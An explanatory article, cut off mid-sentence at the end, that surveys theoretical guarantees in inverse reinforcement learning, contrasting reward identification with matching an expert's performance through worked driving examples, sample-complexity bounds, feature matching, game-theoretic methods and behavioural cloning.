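# Identifying the reward versus matching the expert's performance: what inverse reinforcement learning theory guarantees

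## What are the two kinds of guarantee in inverse reinforcement learning?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The agent, called the expert, is usually a person. The learner infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action according to how good it is for the expert. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes down the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well on it.

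Writing down the reward is often the hard part. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Both could drive, but neither believed they could confidently say how much weight each factor should get. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. The same difficulty interests AI alignment researchers, who want AI systems to pursue what people intend. A badly chosen reward can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, and a reward inferred from people might be better.

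Theorists have proved two kinds of guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning. One limits how much worse the learner performs than the expert in the expert's own environment. The other limits how far the inferred reward is from the expert's, ideally tightly enough that the reward stays useful when the environment changes. The two are easy to confuse because many algorithms output both a policy and a reward, and a theorem about the policy may not cover the reward.

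### A decision problem with numbers

Nearly all of the theory uses a model called the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function and the dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps.

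Suppose a driver at a fork in the road has three hours to spend. There are three states (fork, beach, traffic jam), two actions (left, right) and three steps of an hour each, so S = 3, A = 2 and H = 3. She spends the first hour driving from the fork. The left road leads to the beach with probability 0.8 and to a traffic jam with probability 0.2, while the right road leads to each with probability 0.5. She then stays where she arrives for the remaining two hours. Her reward is 1 for each hour at the beach and 0 for any other hour.

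A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected total reward:

$$J_P(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward, $P$ the dynamics, and $s_h$ and $a_h$ the state and action at step $h$. Turning left earns the driver 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, turning right earns 2 × 0.5 = 1, and tossing a coin at the fork earns 1.3. The optimal policy, the one with the highest return, is to turn left.

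Many papers let the process run forever instead of fixing a horizon. To keep the sum of rewards finite, they multiply a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the driver's two possible beach hours count for 0.9 and 0.81, and the return from turning left in the three-hour problem drops to 0.8 × 1.71, or about 1.37. In bounds for the discounted setting, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in this example, replaces H.

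The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, on average, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. For the driver who turns left, the entries are 1 for turning left at the fork, 0 for turning right at the fork, 1.6 for the beach and 0.4 for the jam, which add up to the three hours. Multiplying each entry by its reward and summing gives the return, 1.6 × 1 = 1.6. In symbols, $J_P(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$, where $\mu^{\pi}$ is the occupancy measure. So two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward that depends on state and action, including one the learner never finds out. Conventions differ slightly between papers. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) calls the version that counts only states the state-visitation frequency, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered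 via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) rescales the entries to sum to one.

### The inverse problem, and a reward that explains every expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes: given the states, actions and dynamics, and given optimal behaviour, find the reward that the behaviour optimises. They began by characterising every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, with $P_a(i)$ its row for state $i$, let $I$ be the identity matrix, and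 let $R$ be the list of rewards. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when

$$\left(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\right)\left(I - \gamma P_{a_1}\right)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ and every other action } a.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ gives the expert's expected return from each state. The difference of rows compares the next states under the expert's action with those under the alternative. The inequality therefore holds when no single departure from the expert's policy leads, on average, to states with a higher expected return.

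If $R = 0$, the left side is zero, so the inequality holds for every state and action, in every environment and for every expert. The driver earns 0 whether she turns left or right, so whatever she does is optimal. Any constant reward of $c$ an hour also makes every policy optimal, because every policy returns $3c$.

Ruling out these degenerate answers still doesn't identify the driver's reward. Let an hour at the beach be worth $b$ and an hour in the jam $j$. Turning left earns $1.6b + 0.4j$ and turning right earns $b + j$, so left is optimal whenever $b \geq j$. A learner that watches the driver turn left a thousand times learns only that she likes the beach at least as much as the jam, which could be true whether she loves the beach or dislikes it slightly less than sitting in traffic.

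The behaviour itself doesn't justify ruling out the zero reward either. An indifferent agent may act in any way, including exactly like an agent with a goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference will therefore misread some agents that do have goals. Researchers instead rule out the zero reward by convention. Ng and Russell prefer the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio require each inequality to hold by some margin, which is impossible with a zero reward. They also show that for some combinations of environment and policy, zero is the only state-based reward that works, so ruling it out leaves no state-based solution.

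Constant rewards can be ruled out if the expert is instead modelled as soft-optimal, meaning that she maximises return plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). Under a constant reward, only the bonus would matter, so she would turn left and right equally often at the fork. If she turns left nine times in ten, a constant reward doesn't explain her behaviour. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this exception to argue against the common impression that the reward is unidentifiable in every model.

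Since 2021, much of the theory has aimed to find the whole feasible reward set instead of a single reward. This set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal in the given environment. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it through the advantage of an action, which is the gain from taking that action once and then following the expert, compared with following the expert throughout. For the driver, turning right has an advantage of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. A reward between −1 and 1 is feasible when no action has a positive advantage at any state and step. The set depends on how the expert is modelled. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines one set for an exactly optimal expert, one for a soft-optimal expert and one for a "Boltzmann"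 expert, who chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. A learner therefore has to assume something about how the expert chooses before it can infer anything about the reward from demonstrations.

### How to read a sample-complexity bound

So far the learner has known the expert's policy and the dynamics exactly. Real learners work from samples, and most theorems in this field state how many they need. The form of these statements is easiest to see on a simpler question. Suppose someone wants to know how likely the left road is to be clear, and can only find out by driving it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, it is enough to make

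$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

trips. The share of clear trips then lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, except with probability $\delta$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy and $\delta$ the failure probability, the chance that the sample happened to be misleading. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and $\delta$ = 0.05 the formula gives 185 trips. Cutting the failure probability to a tenth raises that to 300. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises it to 738. Accuracy is expensive and confidence is cheap, and most bounds in inverse reinforcement learning have the same pattern.

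Metelli and colleagues use a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) requirement. An algorithm satisfies it if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the feasible set it estimates lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The sample complexity is the size of the dataset when the algorithm stops.

An upper bound is a number of samples that is enough for a particular algorithm to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ on every problem in some class. A lower bound is a number such that, whichever algorithm the learner uses, at least one problem in the class requires that many samples. When the two bounds agree up to constants and logarithms, theorists regard the question of how many samples are needed as settled for that class. They write $O(\cdot)$ for an upper bound that ignores constant factors, $\Omega(\cdot)$ for a lower bound that does the same, and put a tilde over the letter when they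 also ignore logarithms.

The class of problems matters as much as the number. It might contain every problem with S states, A actions, horizon H and rewards between −1 and 1, or only those with rewards of a certain shape. Enlarging the class can make the worst case harder but never easier. The hardest problem in the class may also be very different from the one at hand. In the road example, the hard cases are those where the left road is clear about half the time. If it were always clear, an estimator that accounted for how little the outcomes varied could stop much sooner. Metelli and colleagues note that their analysis is worst-case, and list bounds that adapt to the particular problem among their open questions.

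Two theorems with the same $\varepsilon$ may also guarantee quite different things, because $\varepsilon$ can measure error in the return or in the reward. An error of 0.1 in return is an error in a total over H steps, while an error of 0.1 in the reward can recur at every step.

A sample can mean one of three things. An environment sample is one observed transition, which doesn't require an expert, since anyone can drive down the right-hand road and see where it leads. An expert query is one observation of the expert's action in a given state. A demonstration is a whole trajectory of such actions, and the expert decides where it goes. If the expert always turns left, no number of demonstrations will show the learner what happens on the right-hand road.

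Published bounds count different kinds of data. Abbeel and Ng count expert trajectories and assume that the learner can already compute a good policy for any reward in the given environment, so their bound doesn't include the samples needed for exploration. Komanduru and Honorio take the expert's policy as given and count samples of the dynamics. In the setting of Metelli and colleagues, the learner can query any state, and each sample pairs one transition with one action of the expert. Their main theorems, however, assume that the expert's policy is already known, so they bound the number of samples needed to learn the dynamics. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) also studies learners that sample the dynamics to improve their estimate of the reward. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) covers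 both learning from a fixed set of demonstrations and learning by exploring the environment and querying the expert.

Expert queries are usually much harder to collect than environment samples. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics laboratory, which can easily change the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles but needs a skilled human operator for every demonstration. An algorithm that needs a million environment samples may be practical in a simulator, but one that needs a million expert queries usually is not.

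### Three measures of success

Let $r^E$ and $\pi^E$ be the expert's reward and policy, $\hat{r}$ and $\hat{\pi}$ the learner's, and $P$ the dynamics of the expert's environment. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a set of dynamics under which someone may want to use the reward, and $\pi^*_{P'}(r)$ an optimal policy for reward $r$ under dynamics $P'$. "Error" can then mean any of three quantities.

| Measure | Formula |
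|---|---|
| Performance gap | $J_P(\pi^E, r^E) - J_P(\hat{\pi}, r^E)$ |
| Reward distance | $\max_{s,a} \lvert r^E(s,a) - \hat{r}(s,a) \rvert$ |
| Transfer error | $\max_{P' \in \mathcal{P}} \left[ J_{P'}(\pi^*_{P'}(r^E), r^E) - J_{P'}(\pi^*_{P'}(\hat{r}), r^E) \right]$ |

The performance gap is the difference in true reward between the expert's policy and the learner's policy in the same environment. The learner's estimated reward is not part of this definition, so a learner could keep the gap small without estimating a reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) state explicitly that their algorithm's guarantee holds even if none of the rewards it estimates along the way is correct. The gap is also meaningful when the expert is not optimal, in which case it can be negative.

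Reward distance ignores behaviour and compares the numbers. When the target is the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ and the learner returns an estimated set $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance between them,

$$\max\left\{ \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \inf_{\hat{r} \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} d(r, \hat{r}),\; \sup_{\hat{r} \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}} \inf_{r \in \mathcal{R}} d(r, \hat{r}) \right\},$$

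where $d$ is the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and step. The distance is small only if every feasible reward has a close neighbour in the estimate and every estimated reward has a close neighbour in the feasible set. Both halves are necessary. A learner that returned the zero reward alone would do perfectly on the right-hand term, since zero is always feasible. The left-hand term catches it: the driver's true reward is 1 at the beach, which is a distance of 1 from zero. Conversely, a learner that returned every reward between −1 and 1 would miss nothing, but its set would include rewards under which the driver ought to have turned right.

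The transfer error again measures behaviour. It is the true reward lost by optimising $\hat{r}$ instead of $r^E$ in environments where the expert may never have acted. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call a reward ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if this loss is at most $\varepsilon$ for each of them. Like Villin and colleagues, they include the bonus for randomness in the return, which makes the optimal policy unique. Without the bonus, $\hat{r}$ may have several optimal policies, and a cautious definition uses the one that earns the least true reward. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the expert's own dynamics and the expert is optimal, the transfer error equals the performance gap of a learner that optimises $\hat{r}$. Villin and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as related to the gap studied in imitation learning.

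The driver example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose roadworks cut the left road's chance of reaching the beach from 0.8 to 0.3. Turning left now earns 0.6 and turning right still earns 1. Here are four rewards a learner might have inferred before the roadworks, each optimised in both the old and the new conditions.

| Inferred reward | Performance gap | Reward distance | Transfer error |
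|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each beach hour | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 for turning left at the fork, 0 for everything else | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 everywhere | up to 0.6 | 1 | up to 0.4 |
| 0.8 for each beach hour, 0.2 for each jam hour, −0.2 for turning left at the fork, 0.2 for turning right | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Halving the true reward doesn't change how an optimal driver behaves, but the halved reward is still a sizeable distance from the true one. Theorists therefore often measure distance between classes of equivalent rewards, such as rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which adds a term computed from a function of states and leaves the optimal policies unchanged under the given dynamics. The reward for turning left reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly in the original environment but sends the driver into the roadworks after transfer. The reward in the last row is the closest of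 the four to the true reward, but it is the only one certain to produce the wrong turn in the original environment, because it gives turning right a value of 1.2 and turning left 1.16. It avoids a transfer error only because the roadworks happen to make turning right the correct choice.

In their survey, Arora and Doshi also argue against judging a learner by the distance between its reward and the true one. Rewards that differ numerically can lead to the same behaviour, and rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. They also object to counting the states in which the learner's policy differs from the expert's, since one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They choose instead to measure how much value the learner's policy loses, relative to the expert's, under the true reward. This works well if the learner stays in the expert's environment.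 Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where it falls short, in which people demonstrate driving on a closed test track and the policy has to work on city streets. Imitation can be enough on the track, but the dynamics are different on the streets, so the learner needs the reward.

Papers use "recovering the reward" to mean achieving either a small reward distance or a small transfer error. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021) treats them separately, first analyzing the error in the reconstructed reward and then its effect on performance in a different environment. For Metelli and colleagues, accurate recovery means a small distance between feasible sets. Villin and colleagues aim to recover rewards that transfer, and judge success by the loss under other dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour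 use "recovers" in a weaker sense, for finding a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal in their own environments. Showing that this reward transfers requires additional conditions. In the driver example, without the bonus for randomness, both a reward for turning left and a zero reward would count as recovered in this weaker sense.

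## What does it take to match the expert's return?

Policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward, so a learner could match the expert's return by reproducing her occupancy measure, without inferring a reward. But the occupancy measure has an entry for every state and action, and in a large problem a few demonstrations provide little information about most of them. Abbeel and Ng showed that matching a much shorter list of numbers is enough when the reward depends on known features.

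### Matching features

A feature is a measurement of the current state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a car, one feature might be 1 in the right-hand lane and 0 elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng assume that a designer can list $k$ features that matter, and that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them, $r^E(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The designer doesn't know the weights $w$, except that their absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature expectations of a policy are the average discounted totals of each feature:

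$$\Phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The return of a policy is then $w \cdot \Phi(\pi)$. Suppose the learner finds a policy $\hat{\pi}$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\left| w \cdot \Phi(\hat{\pi}) - w \cdot \Phi(\pi^E) \right| \;\leq\; \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \Phi(\hat{\pi}) - \Phi(\pi^E) \rVert_2 \;\leq\; \varepsilon,$$

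because the length of $w$ is at most the sum of its absolute values. The inequality holds for every permitted $w$ at once, so the learner never has to work out which one is the expert's.

In the example of the driver at the fork, the two features are hours at the beach and hours in the jam, and there is no discounting. Always turning left gives feature expectations of (1.6, 0.4). A learner that turns left nine times in ten gets (1.54, 0.46), which is 0.085 away. The learner's return is therefore within 0.085 of the driver's for any permitted weights, and the largest difference such weights can actually produce is 0.06.

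To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for a reward with those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

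Suppose the algorithm starts with always turning right, which has feature expectations of (1, 1). Subtracting these from the expert's feature expectations gives (0.6, −0.6), so the weights that maximize the margin are about 0.71 for the beach and −0.71 for the jam. Turning left is optimal under these weights and matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. The performance gap is zero, even though the learned weights differ from the driver's true weights of 1 and 0.

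Matching may also require a mixture of policies. If the driver turned left only three times in four, her feature expectations would be (1.45, 0.55), which neither always turning left nor always turning right reproduces. The algorithm would stop with both policies in its collection. It could then match her by choosing left with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4 at the start of each trip. A person could instead inspect the collection and pick one policy, since at least one performs within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under her true weights.

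As long as the best mixture is more than $\varepsilon$ from the expert, each new policy shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor. Abbeel and Ng use this to show that the algorithm always stops, and that the number of rounds is at most of order $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$.

### How many demonstrations feature matching takes

The learner doesn't know the expert's feature expectations and has to estimate them by averaging over $n$ demonstrations. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in each feature, and the chance that at least one of the $k$ estimates is badly off is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Allowing half of $\varepsilon$ for this error and half for the algorithm's stopping margin, Abbeel and Ng conclude that it is enough to have

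$$n \;\geq\; \frac{2k}{\left(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\right)^2} \ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

In their experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. The discount factor is 0.99, so no policy can earn more than 100. For a loss of at most 10 with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations. Cutting each cell into four would quadruple the number of states but leave this figure unchanged, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of states. If the designer knew that only six regions mattered, about 6,600 demonstrations would be enough.

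The bound can still depend on $S$ through $k$, however. A designer who doesn't know which features matter could give each cell its own feature, which makes every state-based reward expressible. Then $k$ = 16,384 and the bound rises to 44 million. The smaller bound therefore depends entirely on knowing in advance what the expert might care about.

In practice the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than the bound. On the grid, a handful brought it close to the expert's performance. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including a "nasty" one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five, which they judged by eye and by comparing feature expectations. They couldn't report a performance gap because they had never written down a true reward for any style.

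### Playing against the worst reward

Feature matching ties the learner to the expert in both directions. It does almost as well as she does, and almost as badly. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit by treating the problem as a game. The learner chooses a policy $\psi$, possibly a mixture, and an opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is

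$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \; \min_{w} \; \left[ w \cdot \Phi(\psi) - w \cdot \Phi(\pi^E) \right],$$

where the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Features may now lie between −1 and 1. Requiring non-negative weights means that the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad, though not how good or bad.

The value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent chose the weights first. The learner could then choose an optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert.

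The value $v^*$ can also be positive. For example, the driver might always turn right out of habit. The designer knows that beach hours are good and jam hours are bad, so the features are beach hours and minus the jam hours. Turning right gives (1, −1) and turning left gives (1.6, −0.4). Turning left is better by 0.6 on both features, so the learner beats the driver by 0.6 whatever the weights are. If the designer didn't know whether the driver liked the beach, it would be safe to include each feature twice, once with each sign. The opponent could then always find weights under which a departure from her behaviour scores worse. Syed and Schapire show that this doubling forces $v^*$ to zero, so the learner goes back to imitating the driver.

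Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round it computes an optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. It outputs an even mixture of the policies from all rounds. With high probability, the mixture's return is at least the expert's return plus $v^* - \varepsilon$. The number of rounds grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k \ln k$ for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

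The bound on demonstrations improves too. If planning is exact and the features fit the reward, $18 \ln(2k/\delta) / (\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2$ demonstrations are enough, which is about 14,000 for the grid. The factor of $k$ disappears because the weights add up to 1, so an error of 0.1 in every feature expectation changes the return by at most 0.1, however many features there are. Syed and Schapire believed that the same analysis would apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

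They compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. A fast expert who didn't care about collisions had 1.1 collisions a second. Feature matching copied that rate, while the game-playing algorithm drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions a second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. The game-playing algorithm instead drove at medium speed and stayed on the road without crashing. It produced the same results with no expert, which suggests that they came mainly from the designer's knowledge of which features were good or bad and that the demonstrations contributed little.

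Both methods assume that the learner knows the dynamics. Syed and Schapire also sketch the case where it has to estimate them from the expert's demonstrations. The number of demonstrations needed then includes a term that grows as $S^3 A$, up to logarithms. The number of demonstrations is therefore independent of the number of states $S$ only if the learner has another way to learn the dynamics.

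### Copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning fits a policy to predict the expert's action in each demonstrated state, without using the dynamics or a reward. For a long time, theory suggested that it would do poorly on long tasks. One wrong action can take the learner to a state that the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. If it errs with probability $e$ at each of $H$ steps, the chance of an error somewhere is up to $He$, and an early error can lose all of the remaining reward, up to $H$. The expected loss of reward can therefore be as large as $eH^2$.

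Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this penalty comes from the choice of training objective and from how earlier work analysed it. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy that gives the expert's observed actions the highest probability. This loss is already standard, including for training language models to predict text. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner chooses from, and assume it contains the expert's policy. Let $R$ be the largest total reward a trajectory can earn.

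Their analysis compares whole trajectories instead of single steps. A policy, together with the dynamics, gives each possible trajectory $\tau$ a probability. The squared Hellinger distance between two such distributions is

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{\tau} \left( \sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)} \right)^2,$$

which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they have no trajectory in common. Standard results on maximum likelihood imply that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance between the cloned policy's distribution and the expert's is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

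The remaining step is to turn this distance into a performance gap. Suppose the expert is deterministic, so that she always takes the same action in the same state at a given step. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with her at least once in a trajectory. A trajectory without a disagreement costs nothing and any other costs at most $R$, so the gap is at most $R\rho$. It doesn't matter whether the learner or the expert is driving when $\rho$ is measured, because they pass through the same states with the same probabilities until they first disagree. This is how the argument avoids the extra factor of H. Finally, $\rho$ is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. Together,

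$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\leq\; 4R \, D_H^2 \;\leq\; \frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the driver always turns left and the learner turns left nine times in ten, $\rho$ is 0.1, the squared distance is 0.103 and $R$ is 2. The bound on the gap is then 0.82. The actual gap is 0.06, so the bound is correct but loose.

If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$, and the bound grows linearly with the horizon as long as $\ln|\Pi|$ doesn't depend on $H$. This holds with $S$ states, $A$ actions and one rule for all steps, where $\ln|\Pi|$ is $S \ln A$. If the policy may use a different rule at every step, $\ln|\Pi|$ is $HS \ln A$, and the bound grows with $H^2$ again. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved in 2020 that offline cloning can't avoid quadratic growth in this second case.

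The table applies the three formulas to the grid and gives the number of demonstrations each bound requires at 95% confidence. The cloning figures assume a deterministic expert, the same rule at every step, and $R$ = 100 in place of discounting.

| Largest loss, out of 100 | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 14,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | 10 million | 1.4 million | 18 million |
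| 0.1 | 1 billion | 140 million | 180 million |

When $\varepsilon$ is large, the bound on the data cloning needs is much higher than the bound for feature matching, because cloning has to learn an action for each of 16,384 cells while feature matching estimates 64 averages. The gap closes as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because cloning's bound grows with $1/\varepsilon$ and feature matching's with $1/\varepsilon^2$. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that one method would need more data than another. The comparison also leaves out any data feature matching would need to learn the dynamics.

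Querying the expert during training helps less than earlier theory suggested. In Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm (2011), the learner acts and the expert says what she would have done in each state it reaches, so the learner can learn to correct its own mistakes. Foster and colleagues prove that for every algorithm, with or without such queries, there is a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which the expected gap is at least a constant times H/$n$. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics and the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss of reward. Queries can still help in some cases, such as when the policy has a separate rule for each step.

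An expert who randomises is harder to copy. A deterministic expert gives away her choice in a state the first time she visits it, but the probabilities of a random choice have to be estimated, just like the chance that the left road is clear. For this case Foster and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R \ln(n) \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect her expected return. It is the sum over steps of the average squared difference between her expected return before and after she picks an action. For a driver who turns left nine times in ten, $\sigma^2$ is 0.032. For a deterministic expert it is zero, which leaves only the faster term. In the worst case $\sigma^2$ is as large as $H^2$, and then the number of demonstrations must grow with $H^2$ even if there are only two candidate policies.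 Soft-optimal experts always randomise, so the slower rate applies to much of modern inverse reinforcement learning.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction about horizons. They cloned experts on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, rescaling the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same as the task got longer. The loss didn't increase with the horizon in either task, but it did in a third, closing a string of brackets in the right order, where longer strings also require a more complex expert.

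### Using a reward class to avoid compounding errors

Cloning has to reproduce the expert's distribution over trajectories, because its bound covers every reward whose total lies between 0 and $R$. A learner that knows more about the reward doesn't have to match the whole distribution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) considers a learner that knows the dynamics and a class $\mathcal{R}$ containing the true reward. For each candidate policy, the learner finds the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ under which the policy's return falls furthest below that of the demonstrations. It then picks the policy that minimizes this shortfall minus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy.

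Let $\Delta_n$ be the largest difference, over all rewards in $\mathcal{R}$, between the expert's true return and her average return in the $n$ demonstrations. Let $\Delta_{\text{ent}}$ be the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies. Then

$$J(\pi^E, r^E) - J(\hat{\pi}, r^E) \;\leq\; \beta \Delta_{\text{ent}} + 2\Delta_n.$$

The proof uses the fact that the true reward is in the class, so the gap is at most the learner's largest shortfall from the expert over that class. Replacing the expert's true returns with her returns in the demonstrations changes that shortfall by at most $\Delta_n$. The learner could have chosen the expert's own policy, whose shortfall from the demonstrations is at most another $\Delta_n$. It would choose a policy with a larger shortfall only if the entropy bonus made up the difference, which is therefore at most $\beta\Delta_{\text{ent}}$.

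For rewards that are linear in features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta_n \;\leq\; B_\theta \left( \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{4B_\phi \ln(2/\delta)}{n} \right),$$

where $B_\theta$ limits the length of the weight vector, $B_\phi$ limits the length of the vector of feature totals, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the summed variance of those totals across the expert's trajectories. As with feature matching, S doesn't appear. An expert whose trajectories are all much alike needs to give fewer demonstrations. The entropy term doesn't shrink as demonstrations accumulate, so $\beta$ has to be small. With four actions and a hundred steps, entropy can vary by up to 100 ln 4, or about 139, and keeping the loss from this term below 1 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.007 or less. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the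 term and gives back a guarantee that was already known from Syed and Schapire and later work. What is new is that the guarantee extends to learners with an entropy bonus, which many current algorithms use. (The theorem that gives the paper its title, a faster rate for the reward's parameters, has a different target.)

This bound improves on cloning when the expert's trajectories are hard to reproduce but her feature totals are easy to estimate. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) studied offline learners that don't know the dynamics and return smooth policies with the same amount of randomness in every state, as common forms of cloning do. They proved that these learners' errors grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues, whose bound is useful only if the learner can get close to the expert in Hellinger distance. A learner that knows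 the dynamics and the reward class can predict where its errors would lead and choose a policy that avoids the ones that could substantially lower its return.

Cloning has the advantage when the expert's policy is simple but no reward in the class explains it. For example, a lane-keeping rule might be a simple function of the car's position without being optimal for any combination of the designer's features.

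### When the learner can't act like the expert

The proof in *Fast Rates* assumes that the learner could have chosen the expert's policy, and Foster and colleagues make a similar assumption. Real learners often can't choose that policy, a problem theorists call misspecification. For example, a humanoid robot has different joints from the person it copies, and a self-driving car has different sensors from a human driver.

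When no available policy matches the expert exactly, the harm to cloning depends on how the mismatch is measured. Suppose the best available policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of steps. Foster and colleagues note that the older form of cloning, which counts wrong actions, can then lose an additional $RH\varepsilon_0$, and that this is tight in general. With $R = H = 100$, disagreeing on one step in a thousand could reduce the return by another 10. Under a stricter measure, which compares whole trajectories, cloning with the logarithmic loss falls short by only $R$ times the mismatch. But this measure is infinite if every available policy rules out something the expert does, as it would be for a robot that lacks one of the expert's joints.

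*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks whether inverse reinforcement learning can do better. It begins with a lower bound from Jia and colleagues (2024), who show that for some problems with $2^H$ candidate policies, none of them the expert's, finding a policy within 1/4 of the best requires a number of expert queries or environment samples proportional to $2^H$. With $H = 30$ steps, that is on the order of a billion. The bound holds even if the expert answers each query with the exact value of an action, which is much more information than a demonstration provides.

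The obstacle is not a shortage of demonstrations. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that gets by with few of them. For every pair of candidate policies, it finds the function of state and action that best tells the two apart. It then picks the policy whose averages of all these functions are closest to the expert's. With $M$ observed state-action pairs, the performance gap is at most

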